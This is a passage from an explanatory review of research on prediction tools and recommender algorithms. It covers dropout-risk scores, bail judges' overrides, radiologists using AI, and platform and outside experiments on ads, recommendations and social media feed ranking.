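The system was more pessimistic about white pupils, which made its scores misleading for comparing pupils of different races. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, it gave white pupils a score of around 0.35 and non-white pupils closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these white pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

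Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped. They compared pupils just on either side of a cut-off score of about 0.755. Pupils slightly below it usually got a high-risk label, and those slightly above it got a moderate one. Pupils with such close scores should be nearly identical in other respects, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would be evidence that the label made a difference.

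| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but also with a useful one, since 4.8 points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study therefore found no reliable evidence of a benefit, but it didn't show that there was none. It also measured only the effect of changing the label of borderline pupils. If a school used the system to help its most troubled pupils and treated borderline pupils the same whatever their label, this comparison would miss the benefit.

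Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were not encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that the US Department of Education ran in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly fewer students who were often absent, but the trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial, which lasted two years in 41 schools, had similar results.

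One possible reason for a small effect in Wisconsin is that schools received forecasts without a plan for acting on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no specific instructions for using the scores and did not systematically record what they did for pupils. Perdomo and colleagues also mention a lack of guidance and resources, but consider this explanation plausible rather than proven.

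Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools needed individual forecasts. Wisconsin is so segregated by income and race that a pupil's school and district already indicate much of the pupil's risk of dropping out. One in ten of the state's dropouts came from five schools. Within a school, test scores and other facts about individual pupils were only weakly related to graduation. Adding them to the model made its forecasts slightly more accurate, but the researchers calculate that the state could have raised graduation just as much by directing help according to school and district data alone. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

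The calculation assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works only for pupils with a particular problem, a school still needs to find those pupils, and a dropout score would not identify them. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

### When a person has the final say

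Judges, doctors and teachers can overrule a forecast, and sometimes they should. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large US city where bail judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Because outcomes were missing for detained defendants, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the results of judges with different release rates. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants.

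When judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Automating the decision would therefore have reduced misconduct overall, but it would also have taken decisions away from the 10% of judges who improved on the algorithm.

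The better judges had similar experience to the others and used the information in the algorithm's data in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

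In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. According to Angelova and colleagues, the AI predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had the history.

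Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI predictions were good enough to help, but radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease initially has a 50% chance of being present, and a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each, taken alone, raise the odds to 4 to 1. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both are based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

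The Swedish screening trial avoided much of this difficulty by using the score to decide how many radiologists read a scan, so the radiologists did not have to weigh it in every case. The chest X-ray experiment also used a model from before 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Better models have not always led to better decisions. Sánchez reviews research up to August 2026 and finds clear gains in tasks with a narrow goal, such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. With AI support, doctors in one trial found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis tested GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial doesn't show how doctors would do with a current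 model, but it does show that people can gain almost nothing from having access to a more accurate source.

Relying on AI can also make people worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' rate of finding growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using it routinely. The study compared the periods before and after and had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

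People's reactions to forecasts make the forecasts harder to evaluate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. In the trial, the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. This design assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect how the judge handles the next. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees scores only half the time may never get into the habit of using them.

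Suppose a judge follows 20% of the recommendations they disagree with when almost no cases come with a score, and this share rises by 0.6 percentage points for every 1% of cases that do. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 points. If half the cases have scores, the judge follows 50% of the recommendations they disagree with, and the trial measures an effect of 5 points. If every case had a score, the judge would follow 80%, and the effect would be 8 points. A trial could measure this 8-point effect by giving one judge scores for every case and a similar judge none.

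A trial can also overstate the effect of showing scores to judges. If judges can act on only so many warnings, they may start to ignore them when every case has a score, so a trial that shows scores in half the cases would find too large an effect. Judges may also stop trusting a model after seeing it make mistakes, in which case a more accurate model would help partly because judges would follow its advice more often. Raji and Liu simulated all three reactions using the Dane County data, where the recommendations were right only about 54% of the time. In one simulation, changing how many scored cases each judge received altered the estimated effect for non-white women by up to ten times, but made little difference for white men. The simulations assumed these reactions, so they show how misleading a trial could be but don't measure the error in the original trial.

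The Swedish trial could have a similar problem. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so the same people worked both with and without AI. If using AI had made them less careful when reading without it, the trial would have overstated the benefit of AI.

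## Experiments run by the platforms on their own users

A platform can run a randomised trial far more easily than a hospital or a court. Users accept such tests in the terms of service and rarely know when one is running, so they have no reason to act differently. With millions of people in each group, a test can detect a change in usage of well under 1%.

Platforms' logs record use and spending, but not whether anyone is better off. Most tests last days or weeks, so they miss slow changes in habits. Some platforms therefore keep a "holdout" group that receives none of their changes, to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). Tests that randomise users also cannot show how advertisers would react if every user got the change (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015).

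Companies also control what outsiders learn. The researchers who published a large test at Pandora, an American internet radio service, agreed not to discuss what the results meant for the company's policy.

### How Google's users learned to ignore ads

Showing more ads on a search page brings in more money straight away, but people can also learn from it that the ads are not worth reading. Google's engineers call this ads blindness.

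Suppose that showing 20% more ads brings only 12% more clicks at first, because the extra ads are less relevant. If users then become 15% less likely to click on any ad, clicks settle at 1.12 × 0.85 ≈ 0.95 of their old level. A two-week test would show a 12% gain, although the company would end up with about 5% fewer clicks.

Running the same test for longer does not solve the problem by itself, because seasonal changes and changes to the site can alter the immediate effect of the extra ads by more than users' habits do. Hohnhold and colleagues describe Google's solution, which is to compare people who see the same ads today but saw different ads in the past. One group gets the extra ads every day, usually for about three months. Each day, Google also picks a new group of users who have been seeing the normal number of ads and gives them the extra ads for that day only. If the first group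 clicks less than the second, the difference comes from what its members have learned. As a further check, Google shows the test and control groups the same ads after the test ends and looks for any remaining difference.

Across ten changes to Google's ad system, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines that quality as both the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Google used these findings to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

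Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figure. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, says the cut brought in less money in the short term and more in the long term. This is good evidence that pursuing long-run profit can protect users. But Google had to build a method to discover that it had been showing too many ads, and each result took about three months. The engineers also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes in ad quality.

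### Pandora's 21-month test of ad load

Pandora had a free service with audio ads and an ad-free version for $4.99 a month. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, with three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the results for almost 35 million people in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. The number of ads people heard varied less than planned, partly because the test covered only mobile apps and partly because Pandora could not sell every slot.

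| | Fewest ads | Usual number | Most ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads heard per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Hours of listening in the final month (usual = 100) | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Total ads heard (usual = 100) | 77 | 100 | 134 |

The last row multiplies the other two and is approximate, because the hours include listening by paying subscribers.

At the start of the test, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. The reduction grew to 0.07% by the end, levelling off only after 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would therefore have underestimated the loss of listening by a factor of about three. People listening for less time on the days they used Pandora accounted for 18% of the loss. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or giving it up. An operator that measured only the length of visits, like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, would have missed most of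 the loss.

Advertisers on Pandora limit how often one person hears the same ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. They hear fewer ads per hour because they listen more, which makes ads look more harmful to listening in ordinary records than they are. When Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to the control group's records alone, the estimated effect of an extra ad on listening hours was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the true effect.

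Goli and colleagues report listening and subscriptions, not revenue, but their figures allow a rough estimate of it. If advertisers had paid the same price for every ad, the highest ad load would have raised ad revenue by about 37% based on listeners' early response, and by about 34% based on their final response. Pandora's listeners were far from the point at which Hagiu and Jullien's operator would stop adding diversions, so their departures alone gave the company little reason to limit ads.

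The long-run effect could reverse the short-run gain at Google, but it only reduced the gain at Pandora. One likely reason is that Google earns money when people click, so users can lower its income by ignoring the ads, while Pandora listeners who stay hear the ads anyway.

More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. A six-month test would therefore have measured the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

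The later study also used machine learning to predict how different listeners would respond. Goli and colleagues report that Pandora could increase its profit from subscriptions, without reducing its profit from advertising, by redistributing ads among listeners, though this might leave listeners worse off. A more accurate model would make this strategy more profitable because it would better identify the listeners whom extra ads would push into subscribing.

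### More podcasts, but fewer kinds

An experiment at Spotify tested how much personalising podcast recommendations changed what people listened to. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, the company showed a row of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. One group got podcasts that a model chose using their music listening and demographic details, while the other got the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

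Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalisation increased the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9%. It also made each person's listening less varied and increased the differences between listeners. Suppose two people each play two comedy podcasts and two crime podcasts. If one switches to four comedy podcasts and the other to four crime podcasts, each hears a narrower range of podcasts and the two have less in common.

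It is hard to say whether narrower listening was bad or good for users, since someone who likes only comedy loses nothing by hearing only comedy. Holtz and colleagues state that they did not consider users' welfare, and they treat variety mainly as a commercial concern. They cite earlier Spotify research in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave, and free users with varied tastes were more likely to start paying. That research was not a randomised experiment, so the reason may simply be that enthusiastic listeners choose more variety. The two-week experiment was too short to show whether narrower listening eventually reduces Spotify's subscriber numbers.

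The effects faded quickly after the experiment ended. Spotify chose the recommendations using data collected beforehand and did not update them as people responded, so the experiment showed little about what happens when a recommender learns from its own results.

### A random feed in India

Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with popular ones. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) compares them with random ones, using an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The platform has about 200 million users, and Kalra calls it TipTop to protect its identity. From February to December 2023, TipTop gave about 2 million randomly chosen users posts drawn at random from those in their language, while about 6 million others kept the usual feed. Most of the analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

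In the first month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about two and a half hours from nearly seven. They saw 14% fewer posts and 27% fewer "toxic" ones, meaning posts that Google's Perspective software rated as rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a conversation. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), Kalra says toxic viewing fell mainly because people with a greater interest in such posts used the app less.

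The average combines opposite effects. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic posts, the random feed cut the number by about half, from 38 a month. Among those who had seen the fewest, it raised the number from 10 to about 13, because personalisation had been filtering out toxic posts for them.

Users also resisted the change. People with the random feed were 18% more likely than people with the usual feed to share a toxic post when they saw one, so sharing fell by less than viewing did. Those whose feeds had contained the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of the harm may have moved elsewhere.

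Kalra interprets the drop in use as evidence that people value personalisation because it saves them from searching for posts they like. That is plausible, but use would also have fallen if the usual feed had been keeping people on the app longer than they wanted, as in the two-selves model. Kalra's 2023 registration of the experiment included plans to ask users about their well-being and what they would pay for personalisation, which would test its value to them more directly. A random feed is also a very weak alternative, so the 35% drop measures how much all of TipTop's ranking adds to use, not how much its latest improvement does.

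### Reminders to sleep that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

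The platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions, much as X does. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, it added a small bonus to the scores of these reminders between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app serves a typical user each day.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the group with the bonus and 100,000 from the group without it. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the second group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. A typical user spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, so 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day.

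In each of the eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6–6.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. Total use was 0.8–1.0% higher for the first six weeks, though each weekly estimate was only just distinguishable from zero, and there was no detectable difference after that.

Two checks suggest that the randomisation worked and that the bonus caused the difference. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign used it no more than their counterparts in the other group. The campaign also had no effect on the time people spent on live broadcasts, which the altered ranking did not cover.

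These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. If the whole effect came through the roughly 16% of users who received a reminder only because of the bonus, their late-night use would have had to rise by about 93%. One short video telling people to go to sleep seems unlikely to have directly caused such a large increase.

#### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender caused the lasting effect. Before the campaign, it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related material. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little data that could correct this estimate. The reminders showed these users celebrities, and the recommender used their responses to change what it showed them afterwards.

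The model also includes a threshold, because changing a recommendation policy has costs and a system may ignore weak evidence. Suppose a user would like 30% of the feed to be about celebrities, but the system's estimate is 10%, and it changes the feed only when the estimate moves by more than 5 percentage points. Ordinary viewing provides so little evidence that it gets a weight of only 10%. The new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12%, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign's evidence gets a weight of 50%, the estimate rises to 20% and the feed changes. The change lasts after the campaign's bonus ends because the system keeps the new estimate.

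The contents of people's feeds fit this account fairly well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's feeds had a 3.9% higher share of games videos than the other group's, a 2.5% higher share of anime and a 1.8% lower share of videos about cars. In general, a category gained more if users who liked celebrity videos had also tended to get that category before the campaign.

Users also played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing both the category and the particular video. If the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities, users' interest should have risen mainly in celebrity-related categories, but the increase did not follow that pattern.

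Some of the evidence is weaker. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. People who stay up later may also watch different things, so the extra late-night use could have caused some of the change in feeds rather than resulted from it. The theory predicts the largest effect on people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that order, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also cannot rule out that the videos made people feel more attached to the platform in general.

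If the proposed mechanism is right, the experiment may understate the effect. The platform trains its recommender on everyone's behaviour, so one group's behaviour could have changed the other group's feeds too.

Better matching here means that people watched more of what the app offered them late at night, not that they were glad of it the next day. The campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, and by that standard more accurate recommendations made the outcome worse. Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open.

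The reminders may have helped a few people. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the group with the bonus, but this result was of borderline statistical significance.

An operator can change the feed with good intentions and still have a recommender that learns from users' responses to increase viewing. A campaign that removed those responses from the training data might have avoided this, but the experiment did not test one.

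### What personalisation adds at Netflix

People also watch more when a service helps them find films they enjoy, so none of this shows that better recommendations are generally bad for them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much viewing at Netflix depends on its recommender. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

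Their estimate comes from a statistical model of what two million American users chose from about 7,000 titles. A separate randomised experiment, in which Netflix recommended some kinds of title more or less often, allowed them to check the model. Its predictions of how viewers would switch between kinds of title had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. They then used the model to simulate simpler recommenders:

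| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

By this estimate, the older personalised method provided about two-thirds of the current system's gain over showing everyone the same popular titles, and the next decade of work added the rest. The current system also leads people to watch a wider range of titles than either the older method or the popular list.

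Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch the titles that Netflix recommends to them. People who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. About 51% of that gap exists because they were more likely to watch it anyway, and 7% is the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. The other 42% is the extra effect of recommending it to people who respond unusually strongly. Accurate prediction therefore matters far more at Netflix than simply showing a title.

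Random recommendations would reduce engagement much less on Netflix than on TipTop. One reason may be that Netflix users can search or continue a series they have started, while TipTop's users mostly watch whatever comes next. The Netflix figure comes from a simulation and measures whether people watched something on a given day, not how long they watched.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. They expect that a service that keeps more subscribers gives them something of value, but their model does not identify why a recommendation makes someone watch. It might save the person a search, tell them something about the film, or just catch their eye, and these possibilities have different implications for welfare.

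### An estimate of what shoppers gain

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) estimate that personalised rankings benefit users. Their data come from a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. Some shoppers saw products ranked according to their interests, and others saw a standard list of bestsellers. Those with personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more.

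Donnelly and colleagues modelled how people search through a ranked list and what they are willing to pay, so that they could estimate shoppers' welfare from their purchases. They measured welfare as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a shopper would have paid for a product and its price. They also inferred the retailer's objective from its rankings and found that it gave some weight to profit. The rankings still left shoppers substantially better off than the bestseller list did.

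Both findings can be true because they involve different comparisons. Suppose a shopper would gain 2 from the bestseller list, 10 from the best possible personal ranking and 8 from a personal ranking tilted towards profit. The tilted ranking leaves the shopper 2 worse off than the best possible one, but 6 better off than the bestseller list. Using another model of search, Greminger (2022) similarly finds that rankings designed to maximise revenue can also benefit consumers and are only somewhat worse for them than the best possible rankings. Some consumers may gain more than others, and Uğurel and Yabe describe the gains in Donnelly and colleagues' study as uneven.

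Consumer surplus relies on revealed preference, so it counts an impulse purchase as a benefit if the shopper was willing to pay. This is probably a smaller problem for sofas than for videos watched late at night, because people usually compare sofas and have to pay for them. The experiment also kept prices the same for both groups. If sellers learned that personalised rankings sent them more committed customers, they might charge more, as the favoured shop does in de Cornière and Taylor's model, and some of the shoppers' gain would go to sellers.

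Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may choose rankings that suit customers because they want to keep those customers and grow. In their study, one retailer steered its customers a little and still left them better off. The result is weaker evidence about retailers in general, since a company that steered its customers much harder would have less reason to give researchers its data.

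## Experiments run by outside researchers on social media users

Outside researchers can't change everyone's feed, so they pay volunteers to change their settings or install a browser extension, a small program that records or alters what a web page shows. This lets them measure effects that a company has little reason to disclose, such as how angry a feed makes people. However, their samples are limited to people willing to install unfamiliar software for a few dollars.

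Whether a feed gives people what they want is a separate question from whether it changes their politics. People may be happy with a feed that makes them despise the other party, or regret an evening of videos that had no effect on their politics.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets from both lists, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions its author was expressing, reported their own emotions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

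The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's choices also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers felt slightly happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have picked more emotional tweets in general, especially angry ones.

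The overall preference for the algorithm's choices was tiny. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 would mean that people preferred a random tweet from the algorithm to a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45%. Yet Twitter's own live tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Ranking by predicted engagement increased engagement, but it gave people only slightly more of what they said they wanted, and for politics it gave them less.

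Milli and colleagues then used each user's answers to re-rank the roughly twenty tweets that user had seen, and kept the top ten. This list contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political camps than the algorithm's list.

The new list also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in partisan content. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, so when readers said what they wanted to see, they apparently asked for less abuse of their own side but not of their opponents. The new list made no significant difference to how readers felt about either party. In another version, the researchers ranked less hostile tweets first when a reader had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people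 more of their own side.

The re-ranking is only limited evidence of what a real feed might do. It drew from twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, and used answers people had just given, which a platform would have to predict. Nobody scrolled through the new list, so the experiment could not measure how much engagement would fall. The re-ranking also depends on people's answers accurately reflecting what they want.

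### Time that people would rather not spend

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested whether people want to spend as long on social media as they do, which surveys about individual posts don't show. The experiment involved about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use of social media and a few other apps. Others received money for cutting down over three weeks.

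Participants with the tool set limits on their phone use and cut it by about 16% over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to. They would have had no reason to set limits if they always used their phones exactly as much as they intended. Their behaviour is what one would expect if people resembled the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, who have an impulsive and a reflective self.

People who had received money also continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16%, which is a measured effect, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

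The experiment did not change anyone's feed, so it cannot show how much of the unwanted use comes from ranking by engagement. People might overuse a chronological feed too. The experiment does show that extra time on an app is an unreliable sign of extra benefit to the user.

### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior...*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the political effects of feed ranking by removing it. They worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give randomly chosen volunteers chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from the Center for Social Media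 and Politics (2023).

People on the chronological Facebook feed saw 43% less uncivil content. They also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though such sources had made up less than 3% of the average feed. The chronological feed did not detectably change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

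*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to the reading that ranking has little influence on politics. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching ranking off and switching it on.

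| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on the ranking shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the relevant questions. Turning it off barely changed them, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size. The difference therefore isn't just that one result narrowly reached statistical significance and the other narrowly missed it.

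The most likely explanation is in the last row. The ranked feed showed people more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Some people who were new to it started following conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after returning to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues looked at what their participants' chronological feeds would contain. The feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

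The two experiments agree where they overlap. Guess and colleagues tested only switching ranking off, which had no detectable political effect in the X experiment either. Neither experiment found any change in affective polarisation. The X experiment also measured opinions on events in the news, which people may change more easily than they change parties.

A chronological feed does not show what a person would have seen if ranking had never existed, because years of ranked feeds have already influenced whom people follow. Tests that use a chronological feed as the baseline, including the one by Milli and colleagues, can therefore understate the effects of ranking.

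The account-following explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these people may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to be in control. Only about 1,200 of them took part, and the shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents.

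The experiment also does not show why the ranked feed favoured conservative posts. Those posts may have attracted more engagement, or the company may have preferred them. Earlier research found the same pattern when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners, so the present owner's views can't fully explain it. A change in someone's opinions does not in itself harm that person, and the participants' well-being did not measurably change.

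### Five other ways to rank

Replacing engagement ranking with chronological order changes the whole feed at once. In the Facebook test, it reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested more selective changes in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They ran a competition for algorithms that might improve relations between political camps, then tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own.

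Their extension intercepted the first few dozen posts whenever a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. It sent the text to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people had either their usual feeds or one of these:

- "Uprank Bridging" moved posts and comments up if software rated them highly for qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect.
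- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same but also moved posts down for insults, threats, scaremongering or moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that went against type, such as a Democrat rejecting a left-wing policy.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
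- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the day's feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column is an index of users' own experiences, such as whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that upset them.

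| Algorithm | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The overall effect on polarisation is small. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, a change that, taken alone, was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of growth. They had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many tests one chance finding is fairly likely. A real effect is more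 plausible because four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarisation and all five estimates point in the same direction.

The experiment found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. Even "Add News" did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

"Add News" reduced polarisation the most, but it also worsened users' experience the most, as the last column shows. Both effects were small. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones that people valued. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation by almost as much without detectably worsening users' experience, which makes it the more attractive of the two on these figures.

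#### What a browser extension misses

The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but they averaged under six minutes a day there on Facebook and about three on X. They still saw their normal feeds on their phones, which probably diluted any effect. The extension also did not move ads or posts without text.

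About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates whichever feed they had, so this should not have biased the comparison much, but those who stayed may be unusual. About 62% leaned Democratic.

An outside experiment also cannot change what people post. If a whole platform ranked constructive posts higher, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. That is plausible, though people who write for an audience might also learn to imitate whatever the software counts as compassion, just as they learned to bait replies on X.

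#### Two other re-ranking experiments

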